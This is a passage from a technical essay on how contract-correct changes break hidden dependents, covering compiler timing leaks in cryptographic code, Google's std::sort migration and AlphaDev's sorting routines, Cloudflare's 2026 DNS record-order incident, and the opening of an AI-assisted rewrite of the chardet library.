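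This is direct evidence that better optimizers do more harm when Δ is positive, which the first section derived only from definitions. All three compilers had the same contract and compiled the same functions. The sample is small, with one type of processor and no further rise between 3.3 and 3.9, so it can't show a steady trend. But the as-if rule wouldn't stop the numbers from rising again, whether people or AI agents write the next optimizations.

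Larger studies have found the problem in real libraries. *Breaking Bad* (2024), by Moritz Schneider and colleagues at ETH Zürich, reports that every compiler it covers introduced secret-dependent operations, on every type of processor and at every optimization level. Some of the affected libraries came with formal proofs that they had no such leaks. The most common processor types were less affected, which the study attributes to developers paying them more attention. In Purnal's thread, Michael Scott gave an example from Fiat-Crypto, a project that generates verified cryptographic code. Clang compiled one of its functions to a single branch-free instruction on an ordinary 64-bit Intel processor, but to a branch on RISC-V, a newer design that lacked such an instruction.

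Not every such leak comes from an optimizer. Simon and colleagues cite a 2015 case in which Microsoft's compiler broke a constant-time implementation of the key-exchange method Curve25519. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objected in Purnal's thread that the leak came from Microsoft's library routines for 64-bit arithmetic, not from an optimization. The C standard allowed the leak in either case.

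Bernstein also explained why the usual defences keep failing. Compiler writers look for calculations that can only produce 0 or 1, because these are easy to turn into branches, and they adopt an optimization if it speeds up some small benchmark. A common defence is to move the sensitive step into a separate file, where the compiler can't see what it does. Bernstein asked whether the Kyber fix would still work under link-time optimization, which lets the compiler look across files. Simon and colleagues put the typical gain from link-time optimization at 5 to 10 percent, so large projects increasingly use it. Bernstein's own defence mixes in a `volatile` variable that is always zero. The compiler must assume the variable could change, so it can't determine that the result is a single bit. He relied partly on compiler writers not daring to optimize `volatile` away, and partly on their having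 easier things to do.

### What a correctness proof leaves out

The compilers in these examples were working as intended, and a proof of correctness would not have caught the leaks. The best-known proof of this kind is for CompCert, a C compiler whose developers verified it with a proof assistant. The proof guarantees that if a source program has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program's observable behaviour is one the source program allows. Observable behaviour here means whether the program finishes and what it exchanges with the outside world, so a compiler could remove the erasure or add the branch and still satisfy the guarantee.

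D'Silva and colleagues describe a compiler correctness proof as a game to show where it fails to protect the erasure of a key. An analyst picks a run of the compiled program, and the compiler writer must match it with a run of the source program that looks the same to an observer. If the observer sees only a function's inputs and outputs, the compiler writer can always do this, so removing the erasure as a dead store is correct. If the observer also sees leftover memory, the analyst can pick a run that leaves the key there, and the compiler writer loses because no run of the source program does that. D'Silva and colleagues conclude that the usual proof methods are adequate but the machine model is too coarse, and they suggest adding leftover memory or a clock to it.

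If the compiled program had to match the source program's timing, the compiler could never make it faster. Cryptographers only need the timing not to depend on the secret, which is a requirement on how runs with different secrets compare.

Suppose a contract demands a correct answer within 10 microseconds, and a compiler upgrade changes the timing like this:

| Secret bit | Contract allows | Old code takes | New code takes |
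|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 10 µs | 8 µs | 5 µs |
| 1 | up to 10 µs | 8 µs | 8 µs |

Every run of the new code meets the deadline and none is slower than before, so checking the runs one at a time would turn up nothing wrong. But anyone who compares the running times for the two values of a secret bit can tell which value was used.

A program has an ordinary property if each of its runs, judged on its own, is good. Refinement can remove runs that the contract allows but can't add any, so if all the allowed runs are good, all the refined program's runs are too. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) defines hyperproperties as requirements on the whole set of runs, and refinement can break these. The contract in the table keeps the bit secret in the sense that either value allows any time up to 10 microseconds, so no single measurement rules out either value. The new code keeps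 only one of these times for each value, and the two times differ, so a single measurement reveals the bit.

Some hyperproperties still hold after a compiler drops some of the runs a contract allows. If the contract requires any two runs that differ only in the secret to take the same time, the remaining runs also meet that requirement. But the contract has to include the requirement, and the C standard allows any running time.

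Leaks can also be much harder to check for than errors. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) considered a tool that compares a program before and after dead stores are removed. The tool can confirm in polynomial time, which usually means quickly, that the removal was correct. Deciding whether the removal introduced a new leak is PSPACE-hard even for programs with finitely many states, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, and the problem is undecidable for programs in general. Deng and Namjoshi avoid this problem with a cautious algorithm that runs in polynomial time but sometimes keeps a store it could safely have removed. They also prove that several other optimizations are secure whenever they are correct.

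### Adding timing to the contract

Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020) added the missing requirement to CompCert's contract in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*. They record which way each branch goes and which memory addresses the program uses, which is the information cryptographers try to protect, rather than clock time. They proved that if the source program's record does not depend on the secret, neither does the compiled program's. CompCert needed only mild changes, and they could reuse much of its existing correctness proof.

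This leaves the compiler free to speed up the code, as long as it doesn't introduce a dependence on the secret. The main drawback is having to use CompCert, which optimizes only moderately. In Purnal's thread, Bernstein argued for writing such code directly in assembly language and asked how many people use CompCert. The theorem also doesn't cover data left in memory, or instructions such as division that may take longer for some numbers than for others.

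Simon and colleagues instead added a single operation to Clang, which selects between two values without a branch. It added less than 1 percent to the running time of one cryptographic calculation and made another about 4 percent faster than the hand-disguised code. By comparison, D'Silva and colleagues cite a fivefold slowdown for switching off all optimizations and making the compiled program follow the source in lockstep. As with Ts'o's ext4 patches, the protection has little effect on performance if the optimizer can detect where it is needed, which here requires the programmer to mark the place.

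Simon and colleagues never submitted their operation to LLVM. In August 2025 Trail of Bits, a security company, proposed a new version. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support* notes that the old one no longer works reliably, because current optimizations for 64-bit Intel processors can undo it. The new operation is called `__builtin_ct_select`, and the Kyber step would look like this:

```c
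value = __builtin_ct_select((msg[i] >> j) & 1, 1665, 0);
```

Clang marks the selection so that later optimizations don't change it, then translates it into a conditional-move instruction if the processor has one, or into bitwise arithmetic if it doesn't. Trail of Bits accepts that bypassing optimizations slows the code somewhat. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) reports early tests by the ETH Zürich group in which the protection held at every optimization level tested and the overhead was minimal for most operations.

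Adding the new operation to LLVM has taken longer than planned. *25th November 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes the first announcement, which described it as support for LLVM 21. Alexandre was still revising the code in May 2026 (*Native ct.select support for ARM64*, 2026). The release notes for LLVM 23.1.0 do not include the operation in their list of changes to LLVM's internal language, although that list is not complete.

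Part of the reason is a disagreement about how much protection to promise. Eli Friedman, an LLVM developer, objected that protecting one operation does not protect the secret itself, since the compiler can still introduce a leak wherever else the program uses it. He wanted a special type for secret values that would permit only safe operations, and doubted that cryptographers would be content with a fix for 99 percent of cases. Another participant answered that cryptographers currently put up with the problem in all cases and would be thrilled with such a fix. The proposers agreed that a full guarantee would need more, but considered it out of scope because it would mean changing the C language. Friedman (2025) was still sceptical that November in *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*.

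The operation also does nothing about erased keys or timing differences that come from memory access. It depends on the processor too, and the processor's contract usually doesn't specify timing. Some Arm processors guarantee that certain instructions take the same time for all data, but only while a particular mode is on. Tatham (2025), in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, suggested mentioning this condition in the description of the proposed code change. Tatham, who also maintains the remote-login program PuTTY, wanted the programmer rather than the compiler to turn the mode on, because not every processor has it and switching can take time.

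## Replacing std::sort at Google, and the sorting code found by AlphaDev

Developers of compilers and widely used libraries often learn which programs they have broken only when somebody complains. When Google's engineers wanted a faster sorting function, they could find out in advance by running the tests of the company's own programs. Kutenin (2022), in *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, reports that a couple of thousand tests relied on behavior that the function's specification didn't guarantee, and that repairing them took about a year. The same library also contains sorting code from AlphaDev, an AI system that its developers rewarded only for correct output and speed.

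### The order of equal elements

The function is `std::sort`, from the C++ standard library. Google uses libc++, LLVM's version of that library. The caller hands over a list and, if necessary, a comparator, which is a function that decides whether one element must come before another. When neither must come first, the two are tied and may end up in either order. Kutenin's example, slightly shortened here, sorts two pairs of numbers by the first number in each:

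```cpp
std::vector<std::pair<int, int>> v{{1, 1}, {1, 2}};
std::sort(v.begin(), v.end(),
          [](const auto& a, const auto& b) { return a.first < b.first; });
assert(v[0].second == 1);   // stops the program if {1, 2} comes first
```

Both pairs start with 1, so the contract allows both {1, 1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2}, {1, 1}. The last line accepts only one of these orders. The test still passes, and could keep passing for years, because LLVM's code swaps two elements only if the second must come before the first.

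The order of ties can depend on the sorting method. Suppose a list holds 2a, 2b and 1, and the comparator looks only at the numbers. Swapping the first and last elements gives 1, 2b, 2a. Taking out the 1 and moving the others along gives 1, 2a, 2b. The old libc++ sort used the second method, insertion sort, for up to 30 simple elements such as integers, so these short lists kept their ties in the original order. For longer lists it used quicksort, which swaps elements over long distances. *For what inputs is std::sort unstable?* (2020) gives an example with 31 numbers, to be sorted with even numbers before odd ones. libc++ moved a 2 ahead of a 0 that had originally come before it.

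Quicksort picks one element as a pivot, moves smaller elements to one side and larger ones to the other, then repeats this on each side. On random data, the processor often mispredicts the branches that follow these comparisons. The new sort avoids most of these branches by recording the results of 64 comparisons as bits in a machine word, then swapping elements according to the bits. It also chooses its pivot more carefully. Kutenin reports a gain of around 20 to 30 percent on random data. The changes to the pivot and swaps also change the order of equal elements.

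### Shuffling the list first

To find the tests that relied on the old order, the engineers shuffled every list at random just before sorting it. The result still met the contract, but tied elements came out in random order. Shuffling tests dependent code against many of the implementations the contract allows, while ordinary testing covers only the current one.

Google ran all its tests this way dozens of times. If a test depends on the order of one tied pair, each run has an even chance of exposing it, so the chance that 24 runs all miss it is about 1 in 17 million. However, shuffling can't expose a dependence in code that the tests don't execute.

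Kutenin contributed the method to LLVM as an option (*Unspecified behavior randomization in libc++*, 2021). It is off by default because shuffling takes time. The random number generator is seeded with a memory address that usually changes each time the program runs. The same list is always sorted into the same order within one run, but the order may differ in the next, so a test that relies on the order of tied elements fails intermittently until somebody investigates.

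He applied the same treatment to `std::nth_element`, which can, for example, put the tenth smallest element in tenth place, with the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, in no particular order. This exposed more real bugs per failing test than shuffling before `std::sort` did. Typically, a program had called `std::nth_element` twice to find two elements, and read the first only after the second call had moved it.

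### A year of repairs

Many of the failures were in golden tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy and report any difference, whether or not it matters. Kutenin shows the databases PostgreSQL and MySQL returning the same seven rows in different orders for the same query. Both results are correct because the query asked for sorting by only one column. If a golden test had saved one of them, somebody would have to decide whether the other was also acceptable. The need for such decisions made the migration almost impossible to automate.

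It could also be hard to find the call responsible, since even a small project may sort in hundreds of places. The engineers added a hook that printed where each call to `std::sort` came from, though this sent some programs into an endless loop because Google's memory allocator used `std::sort` itself. They then replaced the calls one at a time with `std::stable_sort`, which guarantees that ties keep their original order. If the test passed, they had probably found the call responsible and could offer the replacement to the team that owned the code. Some teams accepted it, although `std::stable_sort` was 10 to 15 percent slower in Google's benchmarks and needs extra memory. Others realized that their code had a different problem and asked for a different fix.

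Production systems needed more care than tests. During a gradual rollout, two machines may process the same data with different versions of the library. Kutenin imagines a compression program that happens to use `std::sort`, and a second service that compares checksums but hasn't been updated yet. Mismatched checksums could cause errors or even data loss. In a couple of places the engineers had to bring back the old sort so that teams could migrate in their own time.

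Kutenin thinks that languages such as Python, Java and Rust, where the default sort keeps ties in their original order, made the better engineering decision. This protects programmers who assume that order is kept, but switching `std::sort` to that behaviour would also have broken many of Google's golden tests, because their saved outputs recorded how the old sort had reordered ties on long lists. To keep those tests passing, a new sort would have to reproduce the old swaps, which would give up most of the gain.

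### Thirty elements and thirty-one

Some of the programs had broken a precondition, as the client with the 6 kg parcels had. A comparator has to be consistent, which includes never placing an element before itself. A comparator that uses `a <= b` instead of `a < b` breaks this rule.

The old sort would handle the faulty comparator without trouble on 30 integers but might crash on 31. One loop in quicksort steps along the list while the elements come before the pivot. It doesn't check for the end of the list, because a correct comparator should stop it when it reaches an element equal to the pivot. With `<=`, the loop doesn't stop there and may run past the end of the list into other memory. Kutenin found that users had tested their comparators only on short lists.

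Even a plain sort of floating-point numbers can break the rules if one of them is NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero. NaN is neither less than nor greater than any number, so the sort treats it as tied with both 3.0 and 4.0, even though 3.0 and 4.0 are not tied with each other. According to Kutenin, the worst result with the old sort was probably an unsorted list.

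A straightforward check of these rules compares every group of three elements, which for a million elements is about 170 quadrillion groups. The engineers instead shuffled the list and checked at most 20 elements per call, or 1,140 groups. The main goal of the whole project was better performance, but it also turned up several hundred bugs, some of them critical.

### Why Google could count the cost

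Google owned the dependent programs, their tests and its copy of the library. It would benefit from the faster sort and had to pay its engineers for the repairs, so the cost was not an externality for the company as a whole. Nobody in the memcpy or ext4 disputes had a comparable count of the dependent programs.

The count covers tests, some of which were merely brittle, and misses any program whose tests never sort tied elements. Kutenin doesn't put a value on the computing time saved or the year of work, so it is unclear whether the savings justified the effort, though somebody at Google had both a reason and the means to ask.

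### The new sort reaches everyone else

Nilay Vaish (2022), in *Modify std::sort*, submitted the new sort to LLVM that March. His benchmarks for lists of 262,144 32-bit integers include these times:

| Order of the input | Old sort (ns per element) | New sort (ns per element) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.6 | 30.1 |
| Ascending | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| Descending | 1.89 | 2.38 |
| One value repeated | 0.63 | 1.23 |

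The C++ standard limits how fast the number of comparisons may grow with the length of the list, but not the running time. Replacing std::sort could therefore slow down a program that often sorts data already in order, without breaking the contract. For example, Kutenin mentions a library for structured messages, used throughout Google, that sorts fields that are often already nearly in order.

Louis Dionne, who maintained libc++, hesitated because the change brought both gains and losses of 40 to 50 percent. Its supporters answered that random data is more common and that ordered data sorts very quickly anyway. Dionne accepted the change in November, after Vaish combined the benchmarks into a weighted average that showed a gain of about 15 percent. It weighted some tests on random data 1,000 times as heavily as tests on ordered data. The average was a proxy objective, and its weights largely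 determined which users' losses counted.

The new code was also larger. Vaish waited while the Chrome team measured its Android app, which grew by about 65 kilobytes, an increase the team accepted. An engineer who looked after libc++ for Meta's Android apps then asked for a few days to check those apps, and also found the growth acceptable. Unlike Chrome and Meta, most users of libc++ had no one in the discussion, and nobody could run their tests for them.

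LLVM 16, released in March 2023, included the new sort. Within days, Dionne (2023), in *Revert the bitset sort optimization*, reported problems in code that had switched to the new version. Disabling one part of the sort didn't fix them, and only removing the whole change did. A participant suggested that the broken code might depend on the order of ties, but the cause turned out to be invalid comparators, which made the new sort read outside the list.

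Kutenin objected that the old sort did this too, once a list had 31 elements. The new one also did it on shorter lists, so going back would hide the problem only for users with short lists. Dionne agreed that the users' code was wrong and said "I am not blessing their code". But he preferred to keep shipping the slightly broken sort that people had used for years rather than actively make a change that would harm them without giving them any way to detect the mistake. He was willing to break their programs later, once they had a decent way to detect it. He committed the reversal to the LLVM 16 branch on 3 April.

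This position is between Drepper's and Torvalds's in the memcpy dispute. Dionne left the contract as it was and delayed the change until a diagnostic tool was available. Contreras had asked for something similar for memcpy but had not got it.

The tool was a set of checks that stop a program before it reads outside the list. They work only for users who turn on libc++'s assertions, and Dionne estimates in LLVM's change log that 99.9 percent of users do not. For everyone else, his patch turned each check into an assumption that the fault never occurs, which the compiler may use to optimize further. The checks also broke some users' programs, and in May Dionne added a workaround to give those users more time.

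In June 2023, Kutenin's *Add strict weak ordering checks to sorting algorithms* added a more thorough test of comparators. The test is too slow for normal use, so it runs only in debug mode and on a limited number of elements. The new sort then returned in LLVM 17. According to LLVM's *Libc++ 17.0.0 Release Notes*, it is up to 50 percent faster for numbers and about 10 percent faster for other types. Their entry on the sort doesn't mention ties or comparators. The new sort was still in the library in January 2025.

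Speed probably did not require this hazard. In *Safety vs Performance*, Bergdoll (2023) tested 20 sorting implementations with invalid comparators. Six of the seven written in Rust behaved safely, compared with three of the thirteen written in C or C++, and safety did not correlate with speed. Bergdoll wrote one of the Rust sorts, and the speed comparison used one processor and one list length, so the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. If the result holds more widely, Δ is close to zero for programs with faulty comparators, as it was for programs that misused memcpy. Δ is large for golden tests that saved the old order of ties.

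### How AlphaDev learned to sort

AlphaDev comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, set it the task of writing very short sorting routines directly in processor instructions. They treated this as a game for one player:

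1. AlphaDev adds one instruction to the program written so far.
2. The program runs on a set of test inputs, and the game compares its outputs with the correctly sorted ones.
3. AlphaDev receives a reward based on how correct the outputs are and on the program's speed, which the game estimates from the number of instructions or measures directly.

*AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that the test inputs for sorting three elements covered every possible order. Tests for such a small task can therefore cover the contract more or less completely. To measure speed, the researchers timed programs on 100 machines and took the fifth percentile. This was slow, so they timed fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs and had a neural network predict the speed of the rest.

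AlphaDev's best-known discovery shortened the routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17. A standard routine for numbers A, B and C first makes sure that B is no larger than C, and later calculates the smallest of the three. AlphaDev's version calculates only the smaller of A and B, which is enough because C can't be smaller than B. AlphaDev also cut the routine for five numbers from 46 instructions to 42, although the researchers used a version with 43 because it translated into more efficient C++.

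Mankowitz and colleagues submitted the translated routines to libc++, which uses them as building blocks when it sorts longer lists. They report speedups of up to 70 percent for lists of five elements and about 1.7 percent for lists of more than 250,000.

Kutenin doubts that removing instructions contributed much to the speedup. He attributes most of the gain in LLVM's benchmarks to replacing the branches in the old C++ routines with conditional moves, a technique programmers already knew. A modern processor can overlap the removed instruction with other work, so he would not expect removing it to affect a benchmark noticeably. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the conditional moves and the shorter code, but their overall figures don't separate the two. The results also varied with the length of the list. Klauser (2022) reviewed the patch in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for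 sort3, sort4 and sort5* and called its benchmarks for four elements "generally pretty bad".

### What the reward left out

AlphaDev's reward didn't account for tied elements, faulty comparators or the programs that would use the code. LLVM's summary of the patch reports speed gains on random integers and doesn't mention data that is already sorted.

Even so, there is little sign that AlphaDev's routines harmed users. LLVM's change log for the sorting code from February 2023 to January 2025 shows no fix to them prompted by a broken program, and neither DeepMind nor Kutenin mentions one. Some users may have had problems without reporting them to LLVM.

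The main reason is probably that the engineers restricted where the code runs. libc++ uses these routines only to sort numbers in plain ascending or descending order. Two copies of the integer 3 are identical, so every correct sort returns the same list. (Floating-point numbers are a small exception, because 0.0 and −0.0 are equal but not identical.) A change in speed or program size could still affect a dependent. But the order of ties, which had caused most of the work at Google, could hardly matter here, although the reward did not penalize changes to it.

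AlphaDev also worked on a function that decodes compactly stored numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues tested its correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, so a program could in principle earn the full reward and still fail on an unusual input. AlphaDev also found a hash function that was 30 percent faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, which Google released in Abseil, its open-source C++ library. As with GoodFastHash, replacing the old function could break any program that had stored its outputs. In their announcement, Mankowitz and Michi give the speedup and estimate that programs use the new function trillions of times a day, but they don't discuss programs that depended on the old one.

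Later systems let users decide what to score. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps building on the versions that score well. The user writes an evaluation function that runs each version and returns one or more numbers to improve. Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, and scored the proposed rules with a simulator based on past workloads. A user could include the tests of dependent programs in the score, but only for the dependents they know about.

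## The Cloudflare DNS record order incident of January 2026

Google owned the programs that used its sort, so it could run their tests. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, offers a free service at 1.1.1.1 that anyone can use without signing up, so it doesn't know who most of its users are. On 8 January 2026, a change intended to save memory in this service stopped some Linux programs from finding websites and made some Cisco network switches restart repeatedly. Cloudflare undid the change the same day. It is still unclear whether the contract allowed the change.

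Computers reach each other by numerical address, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as www.example.com into addresses. Most programs leave this work to a resolver such as 1.1.1.1, which queries the servers responsible for the name, returns the answer, and keeps a copy for a while for later requests. Some names are aliases for other names. A CNAME ("canonical name") record might identify www.example.com as an alias for cdn.example.com, and a separate address record then gives the address of cdn.example.com. The resolver follows the aliases until it reaches an address and returns all these records in one reply.

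### A list built the other way round

A resolver may keep each record only for a limited time. In an example from *What came first*, Cloudflare's account of the incident (Neuteboom, 2026), the limit is an hour for the alias and five minutes for the address. When the address expires, 1.1.1.1 looks it up again and merges the new address with the alias it still has. If people keep asking for the name, this happens in eleven of the twelve lookups in an hour.

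The old code created a new list, copied the aliases into it, and then added the address records. The new code added the aliases to the end of the existing list of address records. This saved some memory allocation and copying. The reply contained the same records as before, but the aliases now came last.

Many Linux programs look up names with getaddrinfo, a function in glibc. It reads the records in a reply once, from top to bottom, and keeps track of the name whose address it needs. When it reaches an alias for that name, it switches to the name that the alias points to. For a request for www.example.com, the two orders work out like this:

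| Order | Record | Name needed so far | What getaddrinfo does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | www.example.com is an alias for cdn.example.com | www.example.com | switches to cdn.example.com |
| Old | cdn.example.com has address 198.51.100.1 | cdn.example.com | keeps the address |
| New | cdn.example.com has address 198.51.100.1 | www.example.com | skips the record |
| New | www.example.com is an alias for cdn.example.com | www.example.com | switches to cdn.example.com |

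In the new order, the address comes before the alias that makes it relevant, so getaddrinfo skips the address. It reaches the end of the reply without keeping anything and treats the reply as empty.

Even when aliases come before addresses, the order of the aliases can also matter. Suppose cdn.example.com is itself an alias for a third name. If the reply lists that alias before the one for www.example.com, getaddrinfo skips it for the same reason and again finds no address.

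Another Linux program, systemd-resolved, stores all the records in a set before searching it, so it finds the address in either order. Neuteboom says most clients have no trouble with the new order. Reading in sequence is still a reasonable design because it is simpler and always ends after one pass, even if a faulty reply contains two aliases that point to each other.

### The switches

Some Cisco switches restarted repeatedly, a more serious failure than an unsuccessful lookup. Cisco (2026) attributes the restarts to a fatal error in the switches' DNS client and lists three affected product lines: the SG350/SG550, the Catalyst 1200/1300 and the CBS 250/350. iTnews' *Cloudflare DNS reply change crashed Cisco SME switches* reports that the switches restarted every 10 to 30 minutes and that the logged errors involved lookups of www.cisco.com and time servers. Each restart would also have interrupted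 connections for other machines on the network, including any that didn't use 1.1.1.1.

The switches' owners had little evidence linking the restarts to Cloudflare. According to teiss' *Cisco switches hit by global reboot loop triggered by DNS client failure*, the failures began at about the same time on unrelated networks, which suggested either a worldwide trigger or firmware that failed on a certain date. Administrators found they could stop the restarts by turning off DNS lookups or time synchronisation, and then noticed that the crashing switches were the ones using 1.1.1.1.

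Cisco said the problem occurred because the switches could not handle certain replies, and suggested using another DNS server, removing DNS lookups, or entering addresses by hand as workarounds. Cloudflare's status notice had been vaguer, mentioning a conflict with the "expectations" of certain clients. In *Cloudflare CNAME ordering issue?*, a message to a mailing list for DNS operators, Lawrence (2026) asked how those expectations were improper and added that crashing on a reply is hardly a matter of expectations. This seems right, because even if the contract required aliases to come first, a switch should be able to reject a reply that breaks this rule and keep running.

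### Four weeks in testing

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | The change enters the code of 1.1.1.1 |
| 10 December 2025 | Cloudflare releases it to the test environment |
| 7 January 2026, 23:48 | The global release starts |
| 8 January, 17:40 | The release reaches 90 percent of servers |
| 8 January, 18:19 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 8 January, 18:27 | Cloudflare starts to undo the release |
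| 8 January, 19:55 | The old version is back and the impact ends |

The change spent four weeks in the test environment without anyone noticing a problem. Neuteboom attributes this to Cloudflare having no test for the order of the records. The original code put aliases first, in line with the specification, but because the specification's wording was ambiguous, nobody had written a test to check that later versions did the same.

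The way the fault arose would also have helped to hide it. The changed code runs only when a cached alias is still valid but the address record it leads to has expired. A test that starts with an empty cache and looks up each name once never runs that code. A test that did run it could still pass if it only checked that the right records were present, or if it used a tolerant client such as systemd-resolved. But repeatedly looking up a few names with glibc's getaddrinfo would probably have exposed the fault, and glibc is a well-known dependent. To find the Cisco fault in advance, Cloudflare would have needed one of the switches.

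A gradual release usually limits the damage from a bad change, but this one had reached 90% of servers before Cloudflare declared an incident. Most clients were working normally and only some replies used the new order, so the early failures may not have stood out.

After that, the repair took 96 minutes. Flash users had waited months for theirs because they depended on millions of separately installed copies of glibc, whereas Cloudflare runs every copy of 1.1.1.1. That control also meant the change reached users who had updated nothing. Symbol versioning, which settled the memcpy dispute for old programs, would not have worked for Cloudflare, because an ordinary DNS request doesn't indicate which record order the client can read.

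### Was the change contract-correct?

*Domain Concepts and Facilities* (Mockapetris, 1987), known to engineers as RFC 1034, set out much of the contract for DNS. It describes a successful reply from a resolver like 1.1.1.1 as the answer to the query, "possibly preface by one or more CNAME RRs" (resource records). Neuteboom grants that one can read this as a requirement to put aliases first. But the phrase doesn't contain a word like MUST or SHOULD, which later standards use to mark requirements, under rules that date from 1997.

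Mockapetris also writes that order is not significant within a set of records, meaning those with the same name, type and class. The alias for www.example.com and the address of cdn.example.com differ in name and type, so they belong to different sets, and the rule doesn't cover which comes first. Two other passages are worded more broadly, but both concern several addresses for a single name. One describes a difference in the order of an answer's records as insignificant, and the other mentions in passing that DNS does not preserve the order of records. Cloudflare concluded that the standards do not require aliases to appear in any particular order.

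Ten years earlier, Mark Andrews of ISC, which develops the widely used DNS server BIND, had argued the opposite on the mailing list of DNSOP, the DNS operations working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. RFC 1034 includes an algorithm for composing a reply. If the requested name is an alias, the server copies the alias into the answer and starts again with the name it points to. Otherwise it copies the matching records. Andrews (2015) could not see how anyone could follow these steps and end up with the alias last. He knew that many servers collect the records first and write them out later, but he applied what amounts to an as-if rule for DNS, under which a server is broken if its result differs from what the steps would produce.

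The argument is weaker for 1.1.1.1 than for some other servers. The steps Andrews quoted cover names the server itself is responsible for. When a client asks a server to follow up other names on its behalf, as clients of 1.1.1.1 do, the algorithm jumps to a different step. In that step, the server stores the results in the answer, "including any intermediate CNAMEs", with no mention of order. Mockapetris also says, when introducing the algorithm, that the one a server actually uses will depend on its operating system and data structures.

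The phrase "possibly preface" is harder to dismiss, because it describes exactly the kind of reply that 1.1.1.1 sends. "Possibly" most naturally refers to whether there are any aliases, since many names have none, and a preface comes before what it prefaces. So RFC 1034 probably does call for aliases first, although it doesn't specify the order among several aliases.

Neuteboom also cites a passage that gives the client some responsibility, saying that a resolver usually restarts its query at the new name when it meets an alias. If getaddrinfo had done this, it would have found the address. But Neuteboom notes that the passage was mainly about full resolvers, not the small ones built into operating systems. Mockapetris's first reason for having servers do the work is that a simple client may be able to use only a direct answer, so it seems unfair to fault getaddrinfo for being such a client.

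Even full resolvers differ in how they handle an unusual set of aliases. *Cloudflare CNAME ordering issue?* (Li, 2026) reports tests from a 2023 paper in which resolvers received several CNAME records in one reply. BIND and Unbound followed the first, Knot Resolver and PowerDNS Recursor followed the last, and Microsoft DNS picked one at random.

In the disputes over memcpy and `std::sort`, both sides agreed on what the contract allowed. In the Cloudflare incident, RFC 1034 could plausibly be read as either of two contracts, and the change satisfied the looser one but broke the stricter one. Because there was no test for the stricter contract, the looser one applied in practice. Formalizing RFC 1034 for a proof checker would have required someone to choose between them, and that choice would have determined whether the new code could be proved correct.

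### The old order and the Internet-Draft

Cloudflare put the aliases back in front and does not intend to move them again. Neuteboom still holds that the standards don't require this, but argues that some affected clients may never receive an update.

Cloudflare could probably have spared them by giving up very little. Neuteboom doesn't say how much memory the change saved, but the saving came from not building a second list, and the new order was a by-product. Code that inserted the aliases at the front of the existing list would also avoid building a second list, though it would have to move a few records along. Δ was therefore probably close to zero, in which case a simple preference for the old behaviour would have prevented the incident, provided someone had thought of the record order as part of that behaviour.

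Engineers had already discussed record order in 2015. *Ordering of RRSets in DNS Messages* (Abley, 2015), an Internet-Draft (a proposal submitted to the IETF), suggested clarifying the standard. Ray Bellis replied on the DNSOP list that if anything needed clarifying, it was that clients must not depend on the order. Vixie (2015) answered that over a billion simple clients and tens of millions of full resolvers would fail to understand a reply in which the alias came last. He gave no source for these figures, and if they were right, one might have expected a larger incident in 2026. Andrews agreed that clients should be more robust but thought it best to fix the servers, since clients vastly outnumber them. The draft expired without becoming a standard.

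Abley had joined Cloudflare by the time of the incident, and within a week of it he and Neuteboom revived the proposal. *Ordering of RRSets in DNS Message Sections* (Abley and Neuteboom, 2026) would add to the contract the order that clients already rely on. A server would have to treat the answer as an ordered list and add each new set of records at the end. A client could refuse a reply built any other way.

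People on the mailing list objected to this wording, and Abley and Neuteboom summarised their feedback in slides for the IETF's March 2026 meeting. The objectors found it too broad, because it could be read as forbidding servers from mixing a host's older and newer types of address, when only the order of aliases mattered. They also favoured saying that servers should send aliases in order and that clients must accept any order, which would protect old clients without allowing new ones to rely on the order. Abley and Neuteboom also noted in the slides that the same bug had surfaced in 2002 and 2015, and asked the working group to adopt the draft.

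The group had not done so by mid-September 2026, when IETF's *Domain Name System Operations (dnsop)* listed the draft among related proposals by individuals. The draft was not on the March agenda circulated by Overeinder (2026), one of the group's chairs, or in Hoffman's (2026) *Minutes IETF126* for the July meeting. Abley and Neuteboom submitted a second version on 6 August without changing the proposed rules, despite the feedback. In their revision note, they wrote that they had raised the version number "while we wait patiently for wg time" (time on the working group's agenda). The draft will expire on 7 February 2027 unless they renew it again or the group takes it up.

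## The AI-assisted rewrite of chardet in 2026

The chardet library helps Python programs read text of unknown origin. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, puts its downloads at over 130 million a month. In February 2026, he had an AI system rewrite the whole library while keeping its name and interface, whereas the Cloudflare incident came from a small change to a large program.

A program needs a text file's encoding to turn its bytes into letters. For example, the hexadecimal byte E9 means é in Windows-1252, a common encoding in western Europe, and й in the Cyrillic encoding Windows-1251. Many files don't record their encoding, so a program can pass the bytes to chardet's `detect()` function, which looks for typical patterns and returns the name of the most likely encoding, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

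Because chardet guesses a file's character encoding, its contract specifies the form of the answer much more than its accuracy. A version that misidentified the encoding of every Russian file would be useless for Russian text, but it could still have the same functions, arguments and result types.

### Thirteen requirements

Blanchard wanted to drop the LGPL licence that had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. He also thought the old design had reached its limit. Version 5.2.0 identified the encoding of 65 percent of the files in his expanded test set, at 55 files a second. Version 6.0.0 identified 88 percent but processed only 11 files a second, because each added language meant running more detectors on every byte.

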